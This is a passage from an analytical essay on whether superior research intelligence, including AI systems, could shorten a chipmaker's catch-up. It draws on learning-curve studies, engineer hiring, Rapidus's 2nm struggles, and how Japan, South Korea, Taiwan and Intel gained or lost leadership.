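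All of these figures concern the cost of a chip that both firms can already make. They don't show how long a firm needs to get a new node working.

### Learning from output or from engineering

The formula is based on the number of chips made, but Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, concluded that learning comes from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs, not automatically from volume. Appleyard and colleagues describe the statistical analysis behind this conclusion, which used the defect densities of new processes at fabs around the world. It showed that a fab could learn faster at a given volume by assigning more engineers to experiments and problem-solving. These engineers were scarce, so debugging a new process took them away from older ones, which then improved more slowly.

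This partly supports premise 2. If a shortage of good engineering attention limits how fast a fab learns, then superior intelligence would help directly, and AI systems that could watch every process at once might help a lot. Research done before production starts can also help. In the same sample, one group of fabs introduced processes they already understood well, which had few defects from the beginning. Another group introduced processes they understood less well and tried to improve them on the production line. Since bad starts were so hard to recover from, a research team that gave a follower a good start would save it money for years.

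Yet the engineers in these fabs were experimenting on real wafers. Even the group that started well had done most of its learning earlier, in a separate development fab. Hatch and Mowery found that some of this knowledge is specific to the development fab, so firms lose it when the process moves to a production fab. Firms lost less when the two fabs were close together and had the same equipment. For DRAMs, a development fab could not fully reproduce the conditions of mass production, so some makers moved new processes into production earlier. A researcher who had never seen the production fab would lack the same information.

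The formula can be used to estimate roughly how much better engineering would help. If the follower's team learned ten times as much from each wafer as an ordinary team, the effect would be the same as making ten times as many chips. At a 20% learning rate, that would cut the follower's cost by about half. In the first row of the table, the leader's cost would then be 56% of the follower's instead of 27%. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, since none of these studies measured how much a far better team would learn. But it shows that even a very large advantage in learning per wafer would leave a follower with few wafers well behind.

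### Firms that make several products

Most DRAM makers sell two or three generations of chip at once. Making more of one lowers the price of the others, so firms hold back production. Siebert, an economist who has studied DRAM makers, objected that most estimates miss this because they treat each generation as a separate business. Economists infer learning partly from how much firms choose to produce, so missing this reason for holding back can lead them to the wrong learning rate.

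Siebert (2002), in *Learning by doing and multiproduction effects over the life cycle*, corrected for it in data on 64K DRAMs, and the learning rate fell from 51% to 28%. The lower rate seems to support premise 2, since it makes practice less important. But in Siebert (2010), *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms*, a similar correction for 256K DRAMs raised the rate from 11.7% to 20.9%, a difference that was statistically significant only at about the 10% level. The corrected rates, 28% and 21%, are close to the other estimates, so the objection gives little reason to think that practice matters less than Irwin and Klenow found.

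Siebert's work matters more for spillovers. The 2002 paper found no clear sign that firms learned from their rivals. The 2010 paper found that firms gained from rivals' output of the previous generation of chip, but not significantly from rivals' output of the same generation. Siebert takes this to mean that firms need time to absorb what their competitors know. If so, the 78% in the worked example is too favorable to a follower on a new node, because most of the leader's lessons would reach it one generation late. Better researchers might shorten the delay, since working out what a rival did from its products and publications depends largely on reasoning.

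The 2002 paper also found that learning is fastest early in a chip's life. A follower that enters late therefore still has its fastest improvement ahead, while the leader's is mostly over.

### Time and better tools

A firm's cumulative output rises over time, so anything else that improves steadily, such as machines, materials or scientific knowledge, can look like learning from production. Irwin and Klenow tested this by adding a time trend to their model. The average learning rate hardly changed, falling from 20% to 18%, but the rates for some generations changed a great deal. The rate dropped from 18% to 1% for 1M chips and from 16% to 7% for 16M chips, while for 4M chips it rose from 19% to 32%. They also cite an earlier study in which Gruber found no significant learning for DRAMs after allowing for time and current output. The 20% average is fairly solid, but for any single generation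 it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from production experience and how much from other changes over time.

Irwin and Klenow had no data on what firms spent on research after production began, so some of the gains they attribute to output came from that research. Similarly, Goldberg and colleagues say that the spillovers they measure may partly reflect better lithography machines and other inputs, which every foundry can buy from the same suppliers. If ASML and TSMC solve a problem together, other customers of ASML may get the solution with their next machine. Computing is another source of improvement besides production experience. In a talk reported in the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Mowery linked major advances in chip design and manufacturing to the industry's own use of computers.

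The more these other causes explain the falling costs, the more plausible premise 2 becomes. A superior research team could supply ideas, simulations and software without waiting for the follower's output to grow. It could do less about improvements that come built into machines, because the follower would still have to buy or build the machines. According to the figures, nearly all of the apparent learning for 1M chips could have come from something other than practice, but almost none of it could have for 4M chips. Anyone relying on premise 2 would therefore need to know which of the two a new node resembles.

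## Know-how that moves with people

A follower may not need to repeat all of the leader's production runs if it can hire people who worked on them. Engineers who change employers probably account for some of the spillovers described in the previous section. Chipmakers value these engineers enough to pay large premiums to attract them and to sue when they leave. Their moves matter for premise 2 because they show what a firm can learn without producing chips itself and what it still has to learn in its own factory.

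### Three things called talent

The idea of tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he observed that people know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not explain how we do it.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had already built one and described it in print, but nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had a working laser. Contact with a go-between who had never built one did not help. Some of the missing knowledge was ordinary. For example, one wire had to be short, and some builders had got this right without realising that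 it mattered.

The wire example counts partly against both sides of the argument over premise 2. Published papers didn't mention that the wire had to be short, so reading them was not enough. But knowledge can be tacit simply because nobody has noticed it yet. A good enough physicist could probably have worked out the need for a short wire, and anyone who knew about it could have explained it in one sentence.

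People in the chip industry use the word "talent" for three different things:

- ability: how well somebody reasons about a new problem
- experience: what somebody remembers from running particular processes, including what went wrong
- routines: how an organisation keeps its rooms clean, traces faults, hands work from one shift to the next and deals with customers, which no single employee knows in full

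Superior intelligence here means ability alone. An engineer who changes jobs brings ability and experience to the new employer, but not the old firm's routines.

### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

The best-known engineer to take his experience to a rival is Liang Mong-song. He joined TSMC in 1992 and his name is on nearly 500 of its patents, according to the Taiwanese publication Business Next. He had studied at Berkeley under one of the pioneers of the FinFET, a transistor with a fin-shaped channel that the gate controls from three sides. He resigned in February 2009 after TSMC gave the promotion he wanted to someone else. In July 2011 he joined Samsung, and 10 to 20 other TSMC engineers went with him.

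Liang dropped the 20nm process Samsung was then working on and took the company straight from 28nm to 14nm FinFET. Samsung brought this out in 2015, ahead of TSMC's 16nm equivalent. Qualcomm gave Samsung a billion-dollar order, Apple split the production of its next phone processor between the two firms, and TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, admitted to shareholders that TSMC was "a bit behind".

TSMC sued Liang, and its evidence suggests what he had brought to Samsung. Technical analysis showed that Samsung's chips had once resembled those of IBM, whose technology Samsung licensed, but that after 2009 its 45nm, 32nm and 28nm chips became very close to TSMC's. Liang was also using a Samsung email address as early as 2009, two years before he officially joined. A Taiwanese appeal court accepted TSMC's case and barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015.

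This is fairly good evidence that a small group of people can carry years of know-how. But Samsung already had money, modern machines and long experience of making memory chips, so the newcomers had somewhere to apply what they knew. TSMC was also having trouble with its 40nm and 28nm processes at the time. Samsung's lead was brief. TSMC put much more into research, won all the orders for Apple's next processor, and led again at 10nm, 7nm and 5nm.

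Liang moved to SMIC in 2017 on the condition that he could pick 200 Taiwanese and South Korean engineers. SMIC recruiters spent more than a year in a hotel in Hsinchu, TSMC's home city, signing them up. In about a year SMIC's yield at 28nm rose from 60% to over 80%, but the process still failed commercially because UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, reached 98% that year. Liang then skipped a generation again, going to 14nm, and reached a yield of 95%.

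SMIC's gap with TSMC changed much less. Its 28nm process appeared in February 2016, about four and a half years after TSMC's. Its 14nm process went into production in late 2019, about four years after TSMC's 16nm. By density, its best process in 2025 was at least five years behind. The US government had blocked SMIC from buying an EUV machine. Without Liang, the gap would probably have grown faster, but there is no way to tell by how much.

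His years at SMIC suggest that both people and EUV machines matter in chip-making. He helped Samsung overtake TSMC, but at SMIC, without the best tools, he roughly kept the company's position. Business Next concludes from his career that people matter and EUV machines do not.

### HSMC: engineers without a factory

In 2019 and 2020, two new Chinese chipmakers, HSMC in Wuhan and QXIC in Jinan, together hired more than 100 engineers and managers from TSMC. Liu, in Tom's Hardware, relays a report that HSMC offered them two to two and a half times their previous pay, bonuses included. Both firms were aiming for 14nm and 12nm chips, and HSMC planned an $18.4 billion fab by 2022. Its chief executive, Chiang Shang-yi, had run research at TSMC, where he was Liang's boss.

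HSMC never made a chip. Its backers did not provide the money they had promised, contractors went unpaid, and the company mortgaged its one advanced lithography machine. Wuhan's local government took over HSMC in November 2020, and the staff lost their jobs a few months later.

This was a failure of finance and management, so it is weak evidence about the engineers, who never had a production line to work on. It counts more against premise 1, since HSMC had plenty of experienced people but lacked almost everything else. TSMC's reaction also counts against that premise. It asked equipment makers to sign agreements not to sell HSMC or QXIC the tools they had customised for TSMC, presumably because some of its know-how was built into those machines.

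### Rapidus: research and tools without a history

Rapidus, in Japan, has research, machines and money but almost no production history. Eight large companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, set it up in 2022 to make 2nm chips in Hokkaido. It developed its process with IBM, which has strong chip research but no longer runs commercial chip factories. Jacobs (2026), in *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans*, reports that Rapidus went from a plan to a pilot line with EUV machines and working prototypes in under four years.

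Rapidus moved quickly. It began developing wafers with EUV in April 2025 and printed its first 2nm circuits that July, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025). The company's president did not say how many of the chips worked. A year later, Rapidus still had no customer committed to buying in volume (James, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, 2026).

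Progress then slowed. In November 2026 people familiar with the project said that Rapidus could not yet make usable SRAM, according to 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026). SRAM is the fast memory built into a processor, and an advanced chip has hundreds of millions of SRAM cells. Rapidus had needed to make it reliably by the summer to stay on schedule, so it was at least months late. Engineers were also struggling with dust and particles in the cleanroom. Rapidus declined to discuss its technical work but pointed out that an outside panel of experts had reported progress in September.

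Rapidus has had working transistors since 2025. As Shilov reported in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026), turning them into working memory cells appears to be much harder. The yield formula helps to explain why. If each cell fails independently with probability p, the chance that all N cells on a chip work is about e^(−N × p). If a chip has 500 million cells and one cell in a billion fails, 61% of the chips have perfect memory. If one in 100 million fails, fewer than 1% do. Chipmakers add spare cells to replace faulty ones, so the real requirement is looser, but a process that makes excellent transistors can still produce unusable memory.

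In December Rapidus put off its high-performance chips for AI to the year ending March 2029 or later. It still plans to start making simpler chips in the second half of the year ending March 2028. Rapidus says advances in AI have led potential customers to ask for more demanding chips (凤凰网科技, *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产*, 2026). It had meant to give every customer the same process design kit, the set of rules and models that chip designers need to use a foundry's process. It will now release kits in stages.

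According to a Nikkei article summarised by Global Times, Rapidus also has trouble with the production techniques needed for stable output, and its memory cells are improving much more slowly than planned. Both explanations may be true, since faster chips need more complex circuits. According to the same article, TSMC starts each node with easier products and adds harder ones later. Rapidus tried to make both at once but has now adopted TSMC's order. TSMC built up this routine over many generations, although an outsider could have copied it from TSMC's public announcements.

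TSMC has been making 2nm chips for Apple since the summer of 2026, so Rapidus is likely to trail by at least a year and a half on simple chips and about two years on demanding ones. Even this would be a remarkable catch-up, because Japan had no advanced logic production when Rapidus began. The government has already allocated more than 2 trillion yen (about $13 billion), and Rapidus has yet to sell a chip. People close to the project think it may succeed after a delay of several years.

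Rapidus is therefore mixed evidence for premise 2. Research took it from an empty site to working transistors in about three years. Its problems since then have been with dust, memory cells and stable output, where a factory's own experience counts most. Its researchers are not far better than TSMC's, however, so its record does not show how quickly a superior team would solve them.

### TSMC in Arizona

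TSMC's plant in Arizona shows how much easier the job is for a firm that brings its own people, procedures and machines. When TSMC announced the plant in May 2020, many observers expected it to do badly, because costs in the United States are high and few local workers had made advanced chips. In 2023 TSMC did postpone the start of production, saying it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. It also trained American recruits for long periods in its Taiwanese fabs.

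The new site began volume production of 4nm chips in late 2024. In October of that year, a TSMC executive said that its yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. The site had almost no history of its own, so TSMC had evidently transferred most of the know-how that mattered.

Pinelopi Goldberg, one of the economists behind the foundry estimates in the previous section, argued in a September 2024 Taipei Times commentary that learning in chipmaking is tied more to the firm than to a particular node, so a new plant can build on its parent company's experience. Her team's later estimates support a weaker version of this, showing only modest learning from one node to another. But TSMC's Arizona plant does not depend on learning across nodes, because TSMC had already made 4nm chips in Taiwan for years.

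Intel's practice suggests that even the owners of a process do not fully know why it works. Under a policy called Copy Exactly, Intel's new fabs had to duplicate the machines and settings of the fab that developed the process, including details that nobody could show were important. This was easier than finding out which differences mattered.

A company can also have the technology but lack other routines. Yang Guang-lei, a former TSMC research director, told Herald Business in June 2026 that Samsung's foundry has good enough technology but the wrong culture. He sees a foundry as a service business, and says Samsung doesn't put customers first because it is used to selling its own products. He thinks it should spin off the foundry and bring in outsiders at every level. Yang spent much of his career at TSMC and has advised Intel, so he is not neutral. But if he is right, part of the gap between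 Samsung and TSMC would remain however much Samsung's physics improved.

### What hired engineers pass on

Jeon's (2021) doctoral thesis, *The relationship between technological learning by hiring and innovation*, studies this kind of hiring through interviews with 29 managers and engineers from 14 firms in China's chip industry, including large foundries and leading chip designers. She ran a pilot by phone in June 2018 and did most of the interviews in Shanghai and Beijing the following winter, in Mandarin or Korean. The interviews usually lasted about two hours. Taiwanese interviewees were the largest group.

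When the firm lacked a technology, such as 40nm immersion lithography or the metal gates used at 28nm, it hired someone who had worked on it elsewhere, and that person largely repeated their old job. Newcomers working on technology the firm already had traced faults, raised yields and cut costs. Everyone agreed that hiring saved trial and error. One Taiwanese manager guessed that an engineer who had done something before might get it working in half a year, but did not say how long a team without such a person would need.

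The interviews also show why a few brilliant recruits are not enough:

- Even a star engineer needs a capable team. The firms rarely hired whole teams, because that would attract attention, so newcomers had to train local colleagues first.
- Equipment differed from what they were used to. This was a bigger problem at foundries, where the production line works as a set, than at design firms, which could simply buy new software.
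- Firms loaded them with other work, such as plant safety, recruitment and budgets.
- Local engineers deferred to them and seldom argued, so the newcomers' authority discouraged other people's ideas.

Many also held knowledge back. One engineer had seen his firm master the older technology he brought and then recruit new experts for the next one. Another said he taught his team methods but kept the crucial know-how to himself, because sharing it would leave him with no value. Local engineers noticed, and one said he had not learned much.

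Jeon relied on what people told her. She did not measure yields or development times, and she had no comparison group of firms that did not hire. She emailed 500 engineers she found on LinkedIn, and fewer than a tenth took part. The trade dispute between the United States and China was tense at the time, so people might have been cautious. The admissions about holding back are easier to believe because they don't make the speakers look good.

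Several of these obstacles would disappear if the newcomer were an AI system, because it would have no job to protect and a firm could run copies of it in every department at once. Local engineers might still defer to it too readily. But firms paid Jeon's interviewees because they had done the work before, and an AI system with superior ability but no production records would lack that experience.

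### What a written recipe is worth

If the valuable knowledge can be written down, a thief can take it without hiring anyone. A process recipe, for example, lists the settings for each manufacturing step, such as temperature, gas pressure and time. Court cases in South Korea give a rough idea of how much stealing this kind of knowledge helps. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT. That December, prosecutors charged ten people in a related case. The prosecutors allege that a Samsung researcher copied out about 600 process steps by hand before moving to CXMT in 2016, and that CXMT then adapted the steps to its own machines.

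Samsung started mass-producing this generation of memory, known as 10nm-class, in early 2016. Prosecutors say CXMT did so in 2023, but CXMT itself announced 19nm chips, which also count as 10nm-class, in 2019. If the allegations are true, a new company with a detailed recipe and former Samsung staff took three to seven years to make what Samsung was already making.

Without the stolen recipe, CXMT might have taken much longer or failed completely, so the theft could have saved several years. But it did not close the gap. A recipe contains the settings that worked on the original machines, but usually omits the failed experiments, the reasons for each choice, and how far a setting can drift before chips start to fail. CXMT's engineers would have had to find those limits again on their own equipment. The DRAM recipe also did not cover the stacking that high-bandwidth memory needs, and CXMT's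 stacking yields are still poor.

### Could a superior intelligence work out the rest?

The optimistic argument starts from the traces that tacit knowledge leaves. Engineers publish papers and file patents. Analysts can cut open a rival's chip and see the shape of every layer. Toolmakers give their customers instructions and advice. Modern fabs record temperatures, pressures and gas flows throughout each run. A person can absorb only a small part of this, while an AI system could go through all of it, compare it with physical simulations and look for the settings that would explain it. Leaked recipes would reveal more. The system might discover something like Collins's short wire, because the wire's effect follows from known physics.

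TSMC once did something similar with human researchers. IBM announced a way of wiring chips with copper in 1997 and later offered TSMC a licence. TSMC's engineers agreed that copper was the future but doubted that IBM's version would work for them. A team led by six of them developed their own in about a year, according to Business Next, and TSMC was shipping 130nm wafers with copper wiring in 2003. These very able people managed without the inventor's know-how, but they could test their ideas on TSMC's production lines.

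Sceptics reply that much of the knowledge was never recorded. Patents describe what an inventor wants to protect and can leave out the exact settings. Companies seldom publish failed experiments. Sensors record only what someone decided to measure, so they miss habits such as a technician waiting a little longer before opening a chamber. The leader's logs also stay inside its fabs unless someone steals them. Even with TSMC's logs, a follower such as Rapidus would have different machines in a different building, and the logs would not identify the source of the dust in its cleanroom.

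Defenders of premise 2 can answer that the follower needs only a process that works, not the leader's knowledge. It could develop one through its own experiments, which superior researchers would choose better. This seems to me the strongest point in their favour, but it changes the premise, because the researchers would again be learning from experiments on wafers.

The saving could still be large. A process with 600 steps has 179,700 pairs of steps that might affect each other, far too many to test one by one. Ordinary engineers use physics and experience to rule out most of them. If superior researchers could rule out 99.9%, about 180 would be left to try on real wafers. A fab could run many of those trials at the same time, but they would take far longer if each one depended on the result of the last.

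## How Japan, South Korea and Taiwan caught up, and how Intel fell behind

Since the 1970s, Japan and then South Korea have taken the lead in memory chips, and Taiwan has taken it in logic chips, which process data instead of storing it. None of the three had researchers far better than the leader's, so their histories show roughly how long catching up takes with ordinary talent, heavy spending and good access to foreign technology. Intel is a useful comparison because it had talent, money and experience and still lost its lead.

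The gaps are easiest to measure in years for DRAM, where each generation is named for the number of bits a chip stores. A 64K chip stores about 64,000 bits, and the next generations were 256K, 1M, 4M, 16M and 64M. A new generation came out about every three years, according to ETRI, South Korea's state electronics research institute. A firm one generation behind was therefore about three years behind.

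### Japan

In 1976 American firms sold $401 million of the type of memory chip that includes DRAM, and Japanese firms sold $32 million, according to market estimates archived by the Computer History Museum (2013). Japanese firms had already been trying to catch up for more than a decade. They had almost matched the 1K DRAM when the Americans brought out the 4K, and had almost matched the 4K when the Americans brought out the 16K. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) describes how they caught up by working on two generations at once, the 16K that the Americans already had and the 64K that nobody had yet. They developed the 64K in 1979, at nearly the same time as the Americans.

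Japanese firms overtook the Americans in the market at about the same time, mostly with the older 16K chip. When the computer maker Hewlett-Packard tested 16K chips from six suppliers in 1980, the best American firm's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese firm's. The Japanese chips were also cheaper. Irwin and Klenow found that Japanese firms learned no faster than others, so their advantage must have come from something else. Shin points to research that focused more on the production process than on the product, and to greater investment and financial backing. Between 1973 and 1978 Japanese chipmakers spent 17.8% of their sales on plant and equipment, against 12% for American ones. The Japanese firms belonged to large electronics groups that could support them through a slump, while most American chipmakers sold only chips and cut back when sales fell.

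Researchers disagree about how much the Japanese government's VLSI research programme of 1976 to 1980 contributed. Only 15% to 20% of its budget went to joint laboratories, and some historians think that the firms cooperated successfully only on electron-beam equipment. Okuyama, in *半導体の歴史* (History of Semiconductors), gives more credit to two company laboratories set up alongside the programme. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric ran one, and NEC and Toshiba ran the other. The two laboratories worked on making 64K and 256K chips practical, and continued until 1986 without subsidies. Shin thinks the programme mattered mainly because it directed the whole industry towards the next generation of chips.

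Japan also benefited from foreign technology and protected its chip makers from imports. From the 1950s its trade ministry decided which firms could license foreign technology, and it forced changes in the Japanese firm's favour in 40% of the agreements it reviewed, according to Goldberg and colleagues. Tariffs on imported chips were 15% for many years.

### South Korea

South Korea's chip industry began with plants where low-paid workers assembled chips for American companies. The country's first wafer-making company opened in 1974, and Samsung soon bought it. In February 1983 Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, decided to invest heavily in memory chips, and the company had a working 64K DRAM by November. That cut the gap with the United States and Japan from ten years to four, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*. The later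 gaps in this table come from *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009), except for the last two rows, which come from Yoshioka's *韓国半導体産業の技術発展* (Technological Development of the Korean Semiconductor Industry, 2006).

| Generation | Samsung's date | Gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | 1983 | 4 years |
| 256K | 1984 | 2 years |
| 1M | 1986 | 1 year |
| 4M | 1988 | 6 months |
| 16M | 1991 (mass production) | None |
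| 64M | 1992 | Samsung ahead |

Samsung closed a four-year gap in about eight years, so it covered 12 years' worth of the leaders' progress, or 1.5 years' worth per calendar year. Most of the dates are for when chips were developed, which can be long before they were sold. When Samsung announced a 256M chip in 1994, the Los Angeles Times (1994) predicted that it would be in computers made around 2000.

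Samsung bought chip designs from Micron in the United States and production technology from Sharp in Japan because Lee believed that spending time and capital on basic research would only widen the gap, Okuyama writes. A subsidiary in Silicon Valley developed products and passed them to the Korean factory. Samsung also hired Korean engineers who had worked for foreign chipmakers, according to *Explaining Variations in Semiconductor Catch-up Strategies in China, Korea, Malaysia and Taiwan* (Rasiah, Kong and colleagues, 2008). Samsung built its factory in six months, when two to three years was normal.

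In 1984 and 1985 Samsung's investment in chips came to 300% of its chip sales, according to *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry* (Kim, 1996). The memory business lost money for its first seven years, and other parts of the Samsung group covered the losses.

Hyundai entered the industry in the same year. It also had a rich parent group and a Silicon Valley subsidiary, but unlike Samsung it had never made chips or any other electronics. Design faults kept the yields of its first memory chips low until the end of 1985. The subsidiary's products failed in mass production, as did most of the designs Hyundai bought from a small American firm. Its yield on one 256K chip stayed below 30%. Hyundai recovered by making 256K chips for Texas Instruments under contract from 1986, which taught it the production process. By 1988, when it made its first profit, it had the best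 yields in South Korea.

Hyundai was handicapped both by inexperience and by having started with a harder type of chip. Still, it learned more from running another company's proven process than from its own research outpost. Chung (2001), in *The learning curve and the yield factor*, likewise measures the progress of Korean memory makers by their yields. Jeffrey Kim (1998), in *Trouble Management in DRAM Fabrication*, attributes rising DRAM yields to engineers dealing with defects during production.

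Historians disagree about how much the South Korean state helped. ETRI (2015) credits a joint programme that it led from 1986 with the 4M, 16M and 64M chips, and Goldberg and colleagues cite figures showing that the government paid for most chip research in the 1980s. Shin and Kim credit the companies with taking the initiative. Samsung decided to enter the industry after a state research institute had advised that only a country with more than 100 million people could support one. Both views can be right, since the state could pay for much of the research while the companies paid for the factories and bore the losses.

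### Taiwan

Taiwan had only assembly plants in 1976, when the American electronics company RCA licensed its chip technology to a government laboratory. The laboratory built a pilot plant, improved the process over the following decade, and passed it to private firms through licences and spin-offs. UMC and TSMC both began this way. The government took on nearly all the early risk because Taiwan had no large electronics groups like Samsung. The research institute behind the laboratory opened in 1974 but achieved little until research grants began in 1979, according to Rasiah and colleagues.

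Morris Chang had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments before he founded TSMC. TSMC made chips only to other companies' designs, so it did not need to be good at design itself, and it could earn money on older processes while it improved. It took the lead in logic chips in 2018, 31 years after it opened and 42 years after the RCA licence, when its 7nm process went into volume production ahead of Intel's equivalent.

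### The three compared

Most of the Japanese and Korean figures in this table come from Shin. The table has no row for staff because histories of the three industries cover money in much more detail than numbers of engineers.

| | Japan (DRAM) | South Korea (DRAM) | Taiwan (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1976, VLSI research programme | 1983, Samsung's 64K DRAM | 1976, RCA licence |
| Gap at the start | About 3 years | About 4 years | No wafer production |
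| Parity | 1979 | 1991 | 2018 |
| Years taken | 3 | 8 | 42, or 31 from TSMC's founding |
| Earlier preparation | State research projects from 1962 | Wafer production from 1974 | Chip assembly from the 1960s |
| Spending | 17.8% of sales on plant, 1973–78 | More than 50% of sales, 1980s | State paid for the pilot plant |
| Licences | Mainly American | Micron, Sharp and others | RCA |
| Tools | 70–80% imported in 1976, about 50% in 1980 | 97% imported in 1989 | Mostly imported |
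| Customers | Mostly at home, 22% of output exported in 1980 | 90% of output exported in 1989 | Mostly foreign chip designers |

How long catching up took depends on when one starts counting. Japan's three years came after at least 14 years of preparation. South Korea took 17 years, counted from its first wafer plant. The short figures are the better guide for a follower such as China, which already has a large chip industry, and the long ones for a country starting from nothing.

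### Windows of opportunity

Followers usually overtake the leader at an uneven pace. Economists who study catch-up often say that followers get their chance when a "window of opportunity" opens. Carlota Perez and Luc Soete introduced the idea in 1988 for periods when a whole technology changes. Keun Lee and Franco Malerba later extended it to single industries, distinguishing windows opened by changes in technology, in demand, and in policy or institutions. Whether the follower succeeds also depends on how each side responds, and leaders often respond badly because they have more to lose from a risky change.

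Shin applies this to memory chips. In the late 1970s the industry was moving from 3-inch to 5-inch wafers, which hold more chips but are harder to process. The leading American firms were cautious, and Japanese firms were bolder. A decade later Japanese firms were the cautious leaders, and Samsung moved to 8-inch wafers first. An 8-inch line cost 1.4 times as much as a 6-inch line and produced 1.8 times as much, which cut the equipment cost of each chip by 22%. Samsung bought during a recession, when toolmakers were giving discounts, and saved 33%.

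Samsung also made a good technical bet. By the late 1980s memory cells no longer fitted side by side on the surface of a chip, so firms had to either put them in trenches dug into the silicon or stack them above it. The leading makers were evenly split. Samsung chose stacking because it expected trenches to be hard to shrink. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest DRAM makers, chose trenches, but their yields fell and they had to switch to stacking during development.

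Policy and finance also helped the Korean newcomers. A 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan in effect set a minimum price for DRAMs, and prices of 256K chips stopped falling for three years. The Korean firms used the time to recover their investment. Meanwhile, Japanese firms had begun to see DRAMs as a low-profit commodity and were moving money into other chips. VLSI Research (2012) points out that bonds the Japanese firms had sold in the early 1980s to pay for expansion came due in the early 1990s.

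Leaders can stop rivals from catching up by moving first. Samsung ran a pilot line for 12-inch wafers in 1997, two to four years before its rivals, and was mass-producing on them by 2001. Two other changes made memory harder to enter. The number of technical standards a DRAM had to meet rose from about ten in the early 1990s to about 330 by the DDR2 generation, and the leader could influence those standards. Samsung could also move older DRAM lines to flash memory, which kept expensive equipment in use for longer. By 2015 Samsung had led the memory market for more than 20 years. Shin counts only two changes of national leadership in over five decades, both in memory.

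Fourteen American firms responded to Japanese competition in 1987 by forming Sematech, a research group that received up to $100 million a year from the government. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) found that members cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, probably because they stopped duplicating each other's work. The American industry later recovered, but the paper's data gave little evidence on whether Sematech improved productivity, so it is hard to know how much of the recovery it caused.

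The windows account is too easy to apply afterwards, because almost any change of leader happens near some change in technology or policy. It would be a stronger theory if it could be used to predict which changes will matter. The 12-inch wafer shows that a large change can leave the leader in place. The account is relevant to premise 4, the claim that the leader does not pull away, because it suggests that a follower gains most when the leader hesitates or bets wrongly. Superior intelligence might help a follower choose the right bet, as Samsung did with stacking, but it could not make the leader choose the wrong one.

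### Intel's 10nm process

Intel lost its lead over TSMC after making a bad bet on its 10nm process. It had started selling 14nm chips in 2014, before TSMC had a comparable process, and planned to follow with 10nm around 2016. Volume production of 10nm chips did not begin until 2019, after TSMC's equivalent 7nm process.

Intel tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, a bigger step than usual, and its managers later admitted that this was too ambitious. The wiring was one difficulty. The best DUV machines can print wires at a pitch no tighter than about 76nm in one exposure, and halving that pitch gives 38nm. Intel wanted 36nm, so it had to halve the pitch twice, which added steps and chances of error. TSMC settled for 40nm on its 7nm process and needed to halve the pitch only once. Neither process used EUV at first, so Intel's trouble did not come from lacking a machine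 that TSMC had.

Intel changed other things at the same time, including the metal in some of its wires, so much of its experience with 14nm was less useful than usual. Repeated testing eventually raised the yields, which is why Goldberg and colleagues present Intel's 14nm and 10nm work as an example of learning by doing. But this took about three years longer than planned, and Intel lost its lead in the meantime. Apple began replacing Intel's processors in its Mac computers with its own, made by TSMC, in November 2020.

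In July 2021 Intel's new chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, promised five new processes in four years. According to Wikipedia's *Draft:Intel 18A*, Intel later cancelled volume production of one of them, 20A, and the last was 18A. 18A is a 2nm-class process, the same generation as TSMC's newest. Intel (2024) said that its first two 18A products, the laptop processor Panther Lake and the server processor Clearwater Forest, were on track for production in 2025. Panther Lake launched in early 2026, but Clearwater Forest was delayed. The Next Platform's *Fixing Intel Foundry Is Like Stopping Tripping Down The Stairs* (2025) criticized Intel for not fully explaining the delay and noted that some 18A chips had packaging problems.

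Intel's yields have improved but are still a weakness. A company executive said in November 2025 that they had been rising by about 7% a month for seven or eight months, according to TrendForce's *Intel's Two-Front Push* (2025). If he meant 7% of the previous month's yield, a yield of 30% would rise to about 52% in eight months. Lapedus reported in *Analyst* after the Panther Lake launch that Intel was still struggling with yields. Intel admits that results still vary too much, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO recognizes its 18A node for external customers* (2026).

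By July 2026 Intel was making about 30,000 18A wafers a month, nearly all for its own products, according to TechSpot's *Intel troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly* (2026). Intel (2026) announced that an improved version, 18A-P, has entered risk production, the trial stage before full production. Intel hopes to sell this version to other companies, and some have shown interest. Eight years after losing the lead, Intel has a newest-generation process but trails TSMC in yield and outside customers. It has spent about as long trying to catch up as Samsung took to reach parity, despite starting with far more experience.

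### What the cases can show about talent

The side with the better research record often lost. American firms led Japan in inventing new memory chips. Toshiba had a working 16M sample slightly before Samsung, and Toshiba's ran much faster, but Samsung mass-produced the chip first. The same thing happened later in flash memory. Kim describes South Korea's universities and public research laboratories as poorly developed while its firms were catching up, so the country evidently did not need a national lead in research to do so.

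But "research" here mostly means designing new chips. Samsung was very good at finding why a production line was failing, and a superior intelligence could be good at that too. Other firms usually checked the most likely causes of a yield problem one at a time, while Samsung narrowed the causes to about five areas and investigated them all at once. It also used pilot lines to estimate a new product's yield during development, while other firms learned it only in mass production. In 2001 its first full run on 12-inch wafers came close to an 80% yield, which the industry had thought impossible. A team that chose the five areas better would find the fault sooner, but it would still need the pilot line to estimate the yield.

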